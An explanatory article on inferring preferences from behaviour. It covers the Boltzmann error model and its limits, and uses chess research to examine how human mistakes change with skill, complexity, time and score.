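# How human mistakes vary with skill, and what this means for inferring preferences from behaviour

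## What is preference inference, and why does it need a model of human error?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do or which options they prefer. Researchers represent what the person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, so many call the problem reward inference or reward learning. Most recent work comes from robotics and machine learning, where engineers find it hard to write a reward function that makes a machine behave as its users would like. Inferring one from the users' behaviour seems to avoid that difficulty.

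An assistant in a taxi could learn from the driver's routes to suggest ones the driver would choose. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built a similar system in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, to estimate how much the drivers minded things like slow streets and sharp turns. A driver who passes a motorway entrance that would have saved four minutes may dislike motorways, may have missed the entrance while talking, or may not know that the motorway is quicker at that hour. The trace looks the same in every case, but the assistant should draw a different conclusion from each.

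An assistant that treats every action as deliberate will infer from a missed turn that the driver prefers long routes, while one that attributes every action to error will learn nothing about the driver's preferences. Any method of preference inference therefore needs an error model, a rule that gives the probability of each action or judgment for a person with a given reward function. A mismatch between this rule and the way people err is called misspecification, and it can lead the method to include some of the person's mistakes in the estimated reward function as if they were preferences.

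### States, actions and long-run values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting well over time. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, an action is something the person can do there, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the taxi study, the states were more than 300,000 road segments, and the actions were some 900,000 transitions at intersections. The reward was a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of 22 features of a route, including the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

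An action's immediate reward is a poor guide to whether the action is good. Joining a motorway may add half a minute at the ramp but save six minutes later. The better measure is an action's long-run value Q(s, a), which is the reward for taking action a in state s plus whatever reward follows if the person acts as well as possible from then on.

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the reward function, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. E averages over everything the person does not control, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

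Evidence about the reward function comes mainly from demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations are observed sequences of actions, like the taxi routes, and inferring preferences from them is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Comparisons are judgments between options, as when someone looks at two routes on a map and picks one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set, which contains the two options shown in a comparison, or every route the driver could have taken in a demonstration. The larger set makes a demonstration much more informative but also riskier to interpret, since nobody observes which routes the driver considered.

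### The Boltzmann model

The usual error model, the Boltzmann model, makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(b)), or P(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a)) for short,

where the sum runs over all available options b. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

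Suppose a player has three moves, worth 0, −1 and −3. At β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, which sum to 1.42. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probability that the player chooses that move.

| Move | Value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 0 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Small mistake | −1 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Large mistake | −3 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

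Mistakes become rarer as β rises, large ones much faster than small ones. At β = 1, about one mistake in eight is the large one; at β = 3, about one in 400 is. The Boltzmann model therefore allows the mix of mistakes to change with skill, but only towards smaller ones. This limit matters when interpreting evidence that experts and beginners err differently.

Versions of the model differ in how they define Q. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most current IRL algorithms assume either that the person behaves optimally, that they make Boltzmann choices over the optimal Q defined above, or that their behaviour is "maximal causal entropy".

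The last of these adds a bonus for keeping choices spread out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this bonus can describe people who know they slip and so avoid plans that a single slip would ruin.

### Where the formula came from

The idea began in psychology, with experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Their answers were less reliable when the difference was small. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such data, in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two problems with using payoffs as the strengths. The rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding the same constant to every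 payoff changes the probabilities when it shouldn't. Taking exponentials of the payoffs fixes both problems and allows a precision parameter, which is the same as β.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, then applied the rule to games. Players in their model choose noisily according to expected payoff and allow for the same noise in everyone else. They fitted the model to data from several laboratory experiments. Goeree and colleagues stress that, in such a model, mistakes that lose more expected payoff are always rarer than mistakes that lose less, which is a sensible first guess about people.

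Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential differently. Many probability distributions over routes match the drivers' average number of left turns, motorway miles and so on. They used the principle of maximum entropy to choose the distribution that adds no assumptions beyond those averages. In that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is a Boltzmann model over whole routes, and it can give different probabilities from a Boltzmann model over single actions. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The model over whole routes gives each a probability of one third, while the model over single actions gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each.

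The model is popular partly because it is convenient. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that one parameter covers the whole range from random to optimal choice. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can handle demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections to a robot's movement and a person's decision to switch the robot off. Because the model gives every action a nonzero probability, a single odd choice cannot rule out the person's true preferences.

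The Boltzmann formula also has a more principled justification. Suppose the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values, so that P(a)/P(b) = ψ(Q(a) − Q(b)) for some increasing function ψ. With a third option c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(x) · ψ(y) = ψ(x + y). Only exponentials satisfy this, which gives the Boltzmann formula. Pitis builds on this classical step and observes that it needs at least three options, because with two, any increasing function works. But Pitis offers the axioms as a guide to what an artificial agent should do, and whether human errors obey them is an empirical question.

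### From behaviour back to reward

Given an error model, the standard way to estimate a reward function is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most probable. Bayesian methods multiply the probability of the behaviour under each reward function by a prior belief in that function, and keep the whole range of plausible answers. In the taxi study, if the model's drivers make more hard left turns than the real ones, the algorithm raises the penalty for hard left turns, and it stops when the model's averages match the real drivers'.

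A made-up example shows how much the inferred preference depends on β. A driver at a junction can turn left across traffic or take a detour that is two minutes longer, and takes the detour on 73 of 100 trips. Suppose each extra minute counts as minus one point and the left turn as minus w points, so the detour is better by w − 2 points. At β = 1, a 73% share requires an advantage of about one point, so w is about 3 and the driver dislikes the turn as much as a three-minute delay. At β = 0.5, the same choices require an advantage of about two points, so w is about 4. An assistant that assumed the driver made no errors could not explain the choices, because no strict preference fits both the 73 detours and the 27 left turns.

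More data can help. At a second junction, where avoiding the same kind of turn adds four minutes, β = 1 with w = 3 predicts detours on 27% of trips, while β = 0.5 with w = 4 predicts 50%. But this distinguishes the two only because the example fixed the loss at one point per minute. If that loss were also unknown, a driver with β = 1 who loses one point per minute and three per turn would behave exactly like a driver with β = 0.5 who loses two per minute and six per turn.

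The general reason is that β and Q enter the formula only as a product. Tripling every reward and dividing β by three leaves every probability unchanged. As Pitis puts it, choice data alone identify only the product of β and the reward scale. A skilled person who cares little about the outcome and an unskilled person who cares a great deal can therefore produce identical choice data, which is the simplest case of a wider difficulty in telling skill from preference. Rescaling the rewards does not change the trade-offs between them, so both drivers above would accept three minutes' delay to avoid a turn. Setting β to 1 by convention therefore does little harm for one person with a constant β, but it does harm when β varies. If a driver is alert in the morning and tired at night, a method that assumes a single β will make the driver appear to care less about everything at night.

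In practice, engineers often choose β casually. The roboticist Anca Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, calls it a "hacky hyperparameter", meaning a setting adjusted by hand, and proposes estimating it along with the reward.

### Four commitments that data can test

The Boltzmann model is more than a vague statement that people are imperfect. It makes four commitments, and each can turn out false.

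*Only values matter.* Two options of equal value must be equally likely, however different they look and however hard one of them is to notice. This causes a known problem when some options are nearly identical. Pitis imagines a choice among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase each other. The formula gives those ten a combined probability of 91% because there are more of them. *LESS is More* (2020) raises the same problem for robots that predict human movement, where countless possible paths are nearly identical, and traces it to Luce's rule, which concerned distinct options.

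*Under the model, people are always more likely to choose a better option than a worse one.* A trap that led most people to choose the same worse option would contradict the model at every β above zero.

*Errors are independent across decisions.* Under this assumption, once β and the person's values are given, knowing that they made a mistake yesterday doesn't help predict whether they will make one in the same kind of situation today. Jeon and colleagues rely on this when they multiply the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback. If the assumption holds, mistakes average out as data accumulate. But if errors are systematic, they recur in the same kind of situation, and more data only raise the probability that the method assigns to the wrong answer.

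The formula assumes that skill is one number, β, and that raising it makes the best choice more likely in every situation. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) defines skill this way, as a player's responsiveness to payoffs. The best choice becomes more likely because, as β rises, the logarithm of its probability grows at a rate equal to its value minus the average value of the person's choices, which is never negative. Stronger players should therefore choose the best move at least as often as weaker ones in every situation. The idea of one β per person has critics even among economists who use the formula. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2023) starts from McKelvey and Palfrey's suggestion that experience makes people's payoff estimates more precise, but argues that some games are much harder to learn than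 others and sees no reason to expect the same β across them.

If we drop these restrictions and let errors take any form, the error model can explain any behaviour, and we can't infer from the data what the person wants. Goeree and colleagues discuss an objection of this kind by the economists Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, who showed that quantal response models can fit any behaviour if the noise may differ freely from option to option. Goeree and colleagues reply that the standard assumption, independent noise of the same kind on every option, restores firm predictions.

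### Why chess is a useful test

The taxi study shows why these commitments are hard to check in everyday life. On trips held back for testing, the routes predicted by Ziebart and colleagues' model shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' real routes, against 72% for a model that always picked the fastest road. The predictions were better, but nobody had a separate record of what the drivers wanted, so a quirk that the model counted as a preference could equally have been a habit or a mistake.

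Chess reverses the problem because the players' goal is nearly known. They want to win and would rather draw than lose. Researchers can therefore fix the reward in advance and study errors by comparing players' moves against it. Fixing the reward also fixes its scale, just as the price of a minute did at the junction, so they can measure β. Online play provides records of millions of games by people of every strength.

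Skill has its own yardstick in the Elo rating, a number computed from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, counting a draw as half. Ordinary club players often have ratings around 1500, grandmasters around 2500 or more. Glicko ratings, a close relative that several chess sites use, also track how uncertain each rating is. Because ratings depend on results and not on the quality of individual moves, they offer a measure of skill that does not presuppose any particular error model. (The usual Elo formula is itself a Boltzmann model of two options, with players in place of moves, but it describes who wins games and leaves open how they go wrong.)

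Move values come from chess engines, programs far stronger than any human that search possible continuations and estimate how good each move is. Engines traditionally report these values in pawns, but losing a pawn can lose the game in a level position and hardly matters when the player is a queen ahead. Researchers who want Q to reflect the player's goal therefore do better to convert the scores into chances of winning. Positions with few pieces need no estimate, because an endgame tablebase gives the exact result of each one under perfect play. Programmers build tablebases by working backwards from every possible checkmate, and complete tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including kings.

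Chess is an imperfect test case. A player short of time may sensibly settle for a decent move instead of searching longer for the best one, and a player facing a weak opponent may set a trap that a strong opponent would refute. Some people play for beauty or to avoid a dull draw. An engine would count all of these choices as mistakes. Still, a chess player's motives are much less uncertain than a taxi driver's reasons for passing a motorway entrance, and few other activities combine such a clear goal with a separate measure of skill and a computable value for every option.

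## Do people's mistakes look like random noise around the best choice?

Engines and tablebases put a value on each move, so researchers can check whether chess mistakes behave like the noise in the Boltzmann model. A noise model fits averages over thousands of moves well, but it accounts less well for which mistakes players make and in what circumstances.

### A noise model that fits the averages

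Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* (2013), built a model that turns engine values into a probability for every legal move. Those values are its only information about the position. Each player has two parameters, a sensitivity s and a consistency c. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that loses δ compared with it has probability

p = p₀^α, where α = exp((δ/s)^c).

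The best move loses nothing, so its exponent α is 1. Worse moves have larger exponents and therefore smaller probabilities, because p₀ is below 1. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₀.

The loss δ is the difference in pawns, scaled because a pawn affects players' choices less when one side is far ahead. Falling from a level position to one pawn behind gives δ = ln 2, about 0.69, while falling from three pawns ahead to two gives ln 4 − ln 3, about 0.29. In a blog post, *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan interprets s as the ability to tell small differences in value apart (a lower s is better) and c as the avoidance of large errors.

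Two parameters allow more freedom than a single β, but the model makes similar assumptions, which Regan and Biswas state as axioms. A move's probability depends only on the values of the available moves and on the player's parameters. Moves of equal value are equally likely, and raising a move's value never makes it less likely. They doubt the last axiom because it conflicts with the idea in chess that "weaker players prefer weaker moves". A queen sacrifice that forces mate is worth more than a quiet developing move, but a beginner may see only the lost queen.

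Regan and Biswas fitted the model to tournament games from 2006 to 2009, in groups of players rated close to 2200, 2300 and so on up to 2700. For each group, they chose s and c to match how often the players found the engine's first choice and how much value they lost on average. On a fixed set of positions, the expected loss per move fell from 0.092 pawns at 2200 to 0.056 at 2700. A straight line through these results converts a player's moves into an estimated rating. They used this method on the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, which were not in the training data and mostly featured stronger players. Over all 21,397 moves, the estimated rating was 2728, compared with the players' average of 2730.

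Averages are enough for some purposes. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024), for example, presents a model of this kind as a tool for catching cheats. But we can learn little from averages about whether the mistakes are random. Suppose 100 players each face the same 100 positions. The error rate is 10% if every player errs at random in one position out of ten, and it is also 10% if all the players fail only the same ten positions. Only in the random case would the best move be the most common choice in every position.

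Regan and Biswas also found signs that moves are not independent draws. They recommend widening the model's error bars by a factor of 1.15 for the share of best moves and 1.4 for the average loss, to allow for both dependence between moves and flaws in the model. Widening by 1.4 is about the same as counting every two moves as one independent move. They add that a program drawing its moves from the model might seem "plan-less", since each draw ignores the one before.

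### When one good move becomes harder to judge

If the chance of choosing a move depends only on the values of the available moves, two moves of equal value should be equally popular, even when one is much harder to understand. Salant and Spenkuch (2024) tested this in *Complexity and Satisficing* using chess endgames, where tablebases show whether each move wins, draws or loses with perfect play. All winning moves are equally valuable to a player who cares only about the result, but one may force mate in three moves and another in forty.

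They measured a move's complexity by its depth and its width. Depth is the number of moves to checkmate if the winning side mates as quickly as possible and the losing side resists as long as possible. Width is the number of legal replies the opponent has immediately after the move. Both are rough measures of how many continuations a player would have to examine to judge the move.

To check whether complex moves are harder to judge, Salant and Spenkuch ran an online experiment in 2023 with 3,966 chess players. Each participant saw up to 25 endgame positions with one move highlighted and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether that move won, drew or lost. Every correct answer earned a ticket in a raffle for gift certificates. Participants misjudged 37% of the moves, compared with the 67% expected from guessing. The error rate rose by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of depth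 (about 14 moves) and by 2 for each standard deviation of width (about five replies). The effect of depth persisted in comparisons between moves by the same piece in the same position.

Salant and Spenkuch then considered two ways a player might choose a move. In both, the player forms a noisy estimate of a move's value, and the noise grows with the move's complexity. A maximizer estimates several moves and plays the one with the highest estimate. A satisficer looks at moves one by one in random order and plays the first whose estimate passes a threshold, or the last one if none does. They assume the threshold lies between the average estimate of a losing move and that of a winning move.

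The test makes one winning move more complex and holds everything else fixed. The added complexity makes players' estimates of that move's value noisier. If players maximize, the noisier estimate comes out highest more often by luck, so they choose the other winning moves less often. If players satisfice, a winning move would normally pass their threshold, so the extra noise mostly makes it fail more often. They then move on and choose the other winning moves more often.

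Suppose a player considers three winning moves, and the player's estimate of each averages one unit above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One move then becomes more complex, and the standard deviation of its estimate rises to 2.

| Model | Chance of playing one of the other two moves, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model over true values | 67% | 67% |
| Maximization with noisy estimates | 67% | 55% |
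| Satisficing with noisy estimates | 67% | 76% |

The Boltzmann model predicts no change at all. Let W, D and L be the values of winning, drawing and losing moves, and let n with the matching subscript be the number of each. The chance of playing some winning move other than a particular one is

(n_W − 1) · exp(βW) / (n_W · exp(βW) + n_D · exp(βD) + n_L · exp(βL)).

This expression does not include complexity, so the predicted effect of complexity is zero at every β. Economists often derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that people choose the option they estimate to be best and that their estimates are noisy. But that derivation assumes the noise has the same spread for every option, and the experiment suggests the spread is wider for complex moves.

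Salant and Spenkuch ran the test on rated games played on the website Lichess between 2013 and 2020. They kept positions with at most six pieces and at least one winning move and one non-winning move, and dropped each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions so that everyone had experience. This left about 227 million choices by some 237,000 players. On average, 15.5 of the 20.6 legal moves were winning, and players chose a non-winning move on about 6% of their turns, a quarter of the rate expected from random choice.

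Players were about 14 percentage points less likely to choose a winning move when its depth was one standard deviation (about 18 moves) greater, and they were more likely to choose a losing move the more complex it was. In the main test, extra complexity in one winning move raised the chance that the player chose a different winning move. This held for both measures of complexity, when there were few moves to choose from, when every winning move was complex, and in games with long time limits. Salant and Spenkuch then repeated the test separately for each of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 choices, and rejected maximization at the 5% significance level for more than 80% of them.

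Salant and Spenkuch also compared winning moves of equal depth and different width, to test whether players avoid deeper moves because they like to win quickly. If so, deeper moves would be worth less to them, and the Boltzmann model could explain why they avoid them. At equal depth, winning moves that leave the opponent more replies tend to lead to shorter games, because the opponent has more chances to pick a poor defence. A taste for quick wins should therefore make the wider moves more popular, but players chose them less often. This is good evidence against the explanation, though it relies on width, the weaker measure of complexity. In the experiment, with depth held fixed, width clearly affected accuracy among all participants but not among the Lichess users alone.

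The rejection of maximization also depends on how the theory defines it. The theory assumes that a maximizer overlooks complex moves no more often than simple ones, and doesn't rate a move lower because it is hard to evaluate. A player who violated either assumption could produce the same pattern while still choosing the move that looked best. The evidence for satisficing is therefore weaker than the evidence against the Boltzmann model over true values, since that model fails whichever explanation is right.

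Satisficing could also make a worse move more popular than a better one, which the Boltzmann model rules out at any positive β. Suppose a player is content with a draw and has to choose between a simple drawing move, which they would judge good enough 98% of the time, and a complicated winning move, which they would judge good enough 58% of the time. If they are equally likely to consider either move first, they will play the drawing move about 70% of the time. Salant and Spenkuch did not test for such reversals. A direct test requires positions that many players of similar strength have faced.

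### Professionals against an engine of their own strength

The Lichess players had an average rating of 1733 and spent less than two seconds on a typical endgame move. Professionals with hours to think might come closer to noisy maximization. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) studies 106,391 moves by players rated at least 2500 in tournaments between 2014 and 2017.

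Comparing these players' moves only with a strong engine's would not separate weak play from difficult positions. Zegners and colleagues therefore also gave every position to a second engine, limited to a search depth of 12 so that it played at a rating of about 2700. The strong engine then evaluated the human's move and the limited engine's move. If human mistakes came only from limited calculation like the second engine's, the gap between the two evaluations should not depend on things like the score or the clock.

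The gap between players and the limited engine depended on who was ahead and how much time the player had left. Compared with players in level positions, those more than half a pawn ahead were 7.9 percentage points more likely to do worse than the engine, and no more likely to do better. Those more than half a pawn behind were 3.1 points more likely to do better than the engine and 2.5 points less likely to do worse. An extra hour on the clock made players 3.9 points more likely to do better than the engine and 2.5 points less likely to do worse.

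A Boltzmann model over winning chances could explain some of the carelessness of players who are ahead, because half a pawn matters less to someone who is already winning. It also matters less to someone who is already losing, so the model predicts roughly equal carelessness from players who are behind, but Zegners and colleagues found the opposite. To keep the Boltzmann model, one would have to let β vary with the score and the clock.

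Even a varying β may not be enough. Regan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do experts make more errors when they are losing or behind?* (2016), reports that elite players made six times as many large errors when slightly worse as when slightly better. This may be compatible with the finding that professionals play well from behind. When Zegners and colleagues measured performance by the amount lost, players who were behind did somewhat worse relative to the limited engine than players in level positions. The results suggest that players who are behind beat the engine more often but make larger mistakes when they go wrong. A higher β makes all mistakes rarer and large ones rarer still, so it cannot produce fewer but larger mistakes.

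### Faster moves are better, but haste is not the reason

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter studied thinking time in a later paper, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022). Of the 80,359 professional moves they analysed, 57% were the engine's first choice. Each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. The difference was still 1.6 points after they accounted for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and the gap in value between the two best moves.

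Players decide for themselves how long to think, and they stop early when the right move is obvious, so the link between longer thinking and worse moves doesn't show that professionals should think less. Controlling for difficulty may not remove this effect, because the difficulty measure comes from an engine, and a position that is easy for an engine can be hard for a human. Sunde and colleagues explain the pattern with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. More time brings more evidence, but clear cases end quickly, and over many decisions this selection outweighs the benefit of thinking. Measuring the benefit itself would require assigning thinking times at random.

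The correlation between quick moves and good moves is useful for inferring preferences even if moving quickly doesn't cause better moves. A quick choice is, on average, a more reliable sign of what is best than a slow one, but a method with a single β gives both the same weight.

The same data can be used to test whether mistakes are independent of each other. Professionals who had found the best move on one turn were 2.1 percentage points more likely to find the best move on the next, even within a single game and after accounting for difficulty. This link is small, and may exist because consecutive positions are similar or because a good plan covers several moves. Salant and Spenkuch's endgames are a bigger problem for the independence assumption, because players in them tend to go wrong for the same reason whenever the winning moves are complex.

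### Mistake or gamble?

All of this assumes that a move the engine rates lower is a mistake, but a trap that an engine would refute can be a good bet against a human. Suppose a safe move gives a player an expected score of 50%. A trap gives 70% if the opponent misses the refutation and 35% if the opponent finds it. If 70% of players at the opponent's level miss it, the trap averages about 60%, so it is the better choice even though the engine marks it as an error. A player who likes risk might also accept a slightly lower expected score for a livelier game.

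Players seem to manage risk. In *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul (2021) devised a way to calculate how risky each move is and applied it to more than a billion online games. Players' willingness to take risks depended on the state of the game and on who the opponent was, and the opponent's effect differed between experts and novices.

There is also direct evidence that an engine's evaluation leaves out part of a human player's prospects. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish rated as level to within a tenth of a pawn, and compared the results of Lichess games with what the players' ratings predicted. Some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points. This was not just chance, because when Park split the games between two groups of accounts, a position's advantage for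 one side in the first group predicted its advantage in the second. The side that did worse also spent longer thinking. Park cautions that the people who choose an opening may simply play it better than their ratings suggest. Even so, a player who prefers one "level" position to another may have a good reason that the engine's evaluation misses.

The objection applies fully to Regan and Biswas's model, which counts every departure from the engine's first choice as a loss. It also applies to the comparison with the limited engine, as Zegners and colleagues acknowledge. A professional who is ahead may choose a slightly inferior move because it is safe and simple, so what looks like carelessness could be sensible. Zegners and colleagues also looked for signs that players gamble on their opponent's mistakes. Such gambles should be more tempting when the opponent is short of time, but the opponent's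 remaining time had no significant effect on how well players performed.

This problem affects Salant and Spenkuch's endgames less. A win is the best possible result, so a player who sees a winning move and can carry it out has no reason to gamble on a drawing one. Players whose move preserved the win went on to win 74% of the time, compared with 31% for those whose move gave it up. A player who doubted their own technique might still deliberately choose the simplest winning move, and such caution could look like satisficing.

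The experiment avoids this problem. Participants had no opponent to trap and no game to make more exciting, and they earned a raffle ticket only for a correct answer, so neither strategy nor a taste for risk can explain why they misjudged complex moves more often. But they judged moves one at a time instead of choosing between them, so the evidence that players stop at the first move that seems good enough still comes from the games.

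## Do stronger players make the same mistakes less often, or different ones?

Under the Boltzmann model, more skill just means a higher β, so a master should blunder less than a beginner in every position. The prediction holds fairly well for averages over many positions, but in some individual positions stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones. The model also doesn't explain why players at different levels favour different moves.

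### Difficulty counts for more than skill

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to find blunders in endgames with at most six pieces. They collected 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server, where each player had three minutes for the whole game, and 880,000 from tournament games between top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out positions where no legal move was a blunder.

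Their measure of difficulty is a position's blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, the blunder potential is 0.75, and a player moving at random would blunder 75% of the time. Real players do much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder. In a position with blunder potential q, the chance of a blunder is then

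q / (c · (1 − q) + q).

This formula fit the shape of the data well, with c about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The table shows the blunder rates it gives.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The formula is close to a Boltzmann model. If every blunder costs the same amount Δ, then c = exp(βΔ), and raising c from 15 to 100 multiplies β by about 1.7. Raising c divides the odds of a blunder by the same factor in every position. Anderson and colleagues found something similar in both sets of games. As ratings rose, blunder rates fell by about the same proportion at every level of blunder potential, so on average a single number describes skill quite well.

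But skill mattered less than the position. On the amateur server, players rated 1200 blundered less often than players rated 1800 did in positions where the blunder potential was 0.2 higher. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% of the points in games between the two. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. This is consistent with the Boltzmann model, which predicts more errors when there are more bad moves to choose from. But it means we learn more about the position than about the player from a single blunder.

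A prediction test led to the same conclusion. Anderson and colleagues trained a program to identify the blunders among 600,000 decisions, half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time when given only the players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left on the clock. It was right 75% of the time when given counts of the good and bad moves available to the player and then to the opponent, and adding ratings and time didn't improve on this.

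Ratings were more useful within a single position. In 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, a program using only the player's rating was right 62% of the time on average. Comparing players in the same position is the most direct way to test whether more skill always helps.

### Positions that stronger players get wrong more often

Simple endgames recur, so some positions appear several thousand times each in the amateur data. For the most common ones, Anderson and colleagues plotted the blunder rate against the player's rating. In many of these positions, which they call skill-monotone, the rate fell as rating rose. In others, which they call skill-neutral, it was about the same at every rating. In a third group, which they call skill-anomalous, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

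The Boltzmann model can't produce that rise. In every skill-anomalous position that Anderson and colleagues show, the player to move can force a win and can't do worse than draw, so each move has one of two values. Let W and D be the values of winning and drawing moves, and n_W and n_D the numbers of each. The model gives

P(blunder) = 1 / (1 + (n_W / n_D) · exp(β(W − D))).

A win is worth more than a draw, so the exponential grows with β and the chance of a blunder falls. With equal numbers of winning and drawing moves, the chance is 50% when β(W − D) is 0, 27% when it is 1, and 5% when it is 3.

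To make the blunder rate rise with rating, we would have to assume, oddly, either that stronger players have a lower β in these positions, in which case β no longer measures skill, or that they prefer a draw to a win. A preference-inference method that gives each player one β for all positions would tend to treat the mistake as a preference for draws.

The stronger players seem unlikely to have been gambling with these moves, since they already had a forced win. They might have moved more hastily than weaker players, so Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis using only moves that took longer than the median and left the player with at least ten seconds for the rest of the game. The data were noisier, but every position stayed in the same category. Salant and Spenkuch found that complexity misleads players in general, which could explain why a position is hard for everyone but doesn't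 by itself explain why it is harder for better players.

Anderson and colleagues compare this pattern to what psychologists call U-shaped development, in which people get worse at a task before they get better. Young children learning English often say "spoke", then switch to "speaked" once they learn the past-tense rule, and return to "spoke" when they learn the exceptions. Improving chess players could similarly learn a rule that usually works and apply it in a position where it fails, while weaker players haven't learned the rule yet. Anderson and colleagues expect very strong players to get these positions right again, but too few such players had faced them to show this. Nobody has tested whether a misapplied rule is the cause.

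The evidence for skill-anomalous positions is also narrow. It comes from a handful of very common endgames in three-minute games, and the check on "slow" moves counted any move that took more than 0.735 seconds. Anderson and colleagues don't estimate how common such positions are. A few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that more skill helps in every situation, but we can't infer from them how often it fails to help in slower games or with more pieces on the board.

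### Predicting the moves of weaker and stronger players

To study mistakes across whole games, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict the moves people play. They trained each network on 12 million Lichess games between players in one of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. They then tested every network on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out the first few moves of each game and any move made with less than 30 seconds left.

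The researchers compared Maia with versions of two chess engines, Stockfish and Leela. They weakened Stockfish by limiting how far it could search ahead. Leela relies on a neural network that learned by playing against itself, so they used versions from earlier in its training as well as strong ones. The table shows where some of these models were most accurate, meaning their first choice matched the human's move most often.

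| Model | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, early version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

Each Maia network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players at or slightly above the level it was trained on, and less accurate for players further from that level. The Maia trained on 1900-rated players, for example, predicted only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. Every version of the Stockfish engine, including the weakest, predicted strong players better than weak ones. Each version of the Leela engine was about equally accurate at every level.

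Weakening an engine doesn't make it play like a weak human. Limiting Stockfish's depth makes it lose more games, but its mistakes come from what lies beyond its search limit. Within that limit, it still checks the consequences of every move that could matter. A beginner may overlook a capture one move away, but may also follow a familiar plan much further than a shallow search would reach. An early version of Leela has a different problem, since its mistakes are those of a half-trained network. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a search to Maia made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

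These results are also evidence against the Boltzmann model, which predicts that the best move is the most likely one at every skill level. If we take Stockfish's choice at depth 15 as the best move, that prediction matches the move played about 36% of the time for players rated 1100 and 41% for players rated 1900. Maia's predictions match about half the time at both levels.

Some of this gap must come from positions with several good moves, where the engine's choice among them is arbitrary and Maia can learn which one people like. But Maia's lead over Leela was about as large when one move was clearly best. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, although every model predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

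Still, the nine networks often predicted the same move. Networks for ratings 200 points apart agreed in 77% to 79% of positions, and the networks for 1100 and 1900 agreed in 65%. Some of the disagreement probably has little to do with skill, since networks trained separately differ in other ways too.

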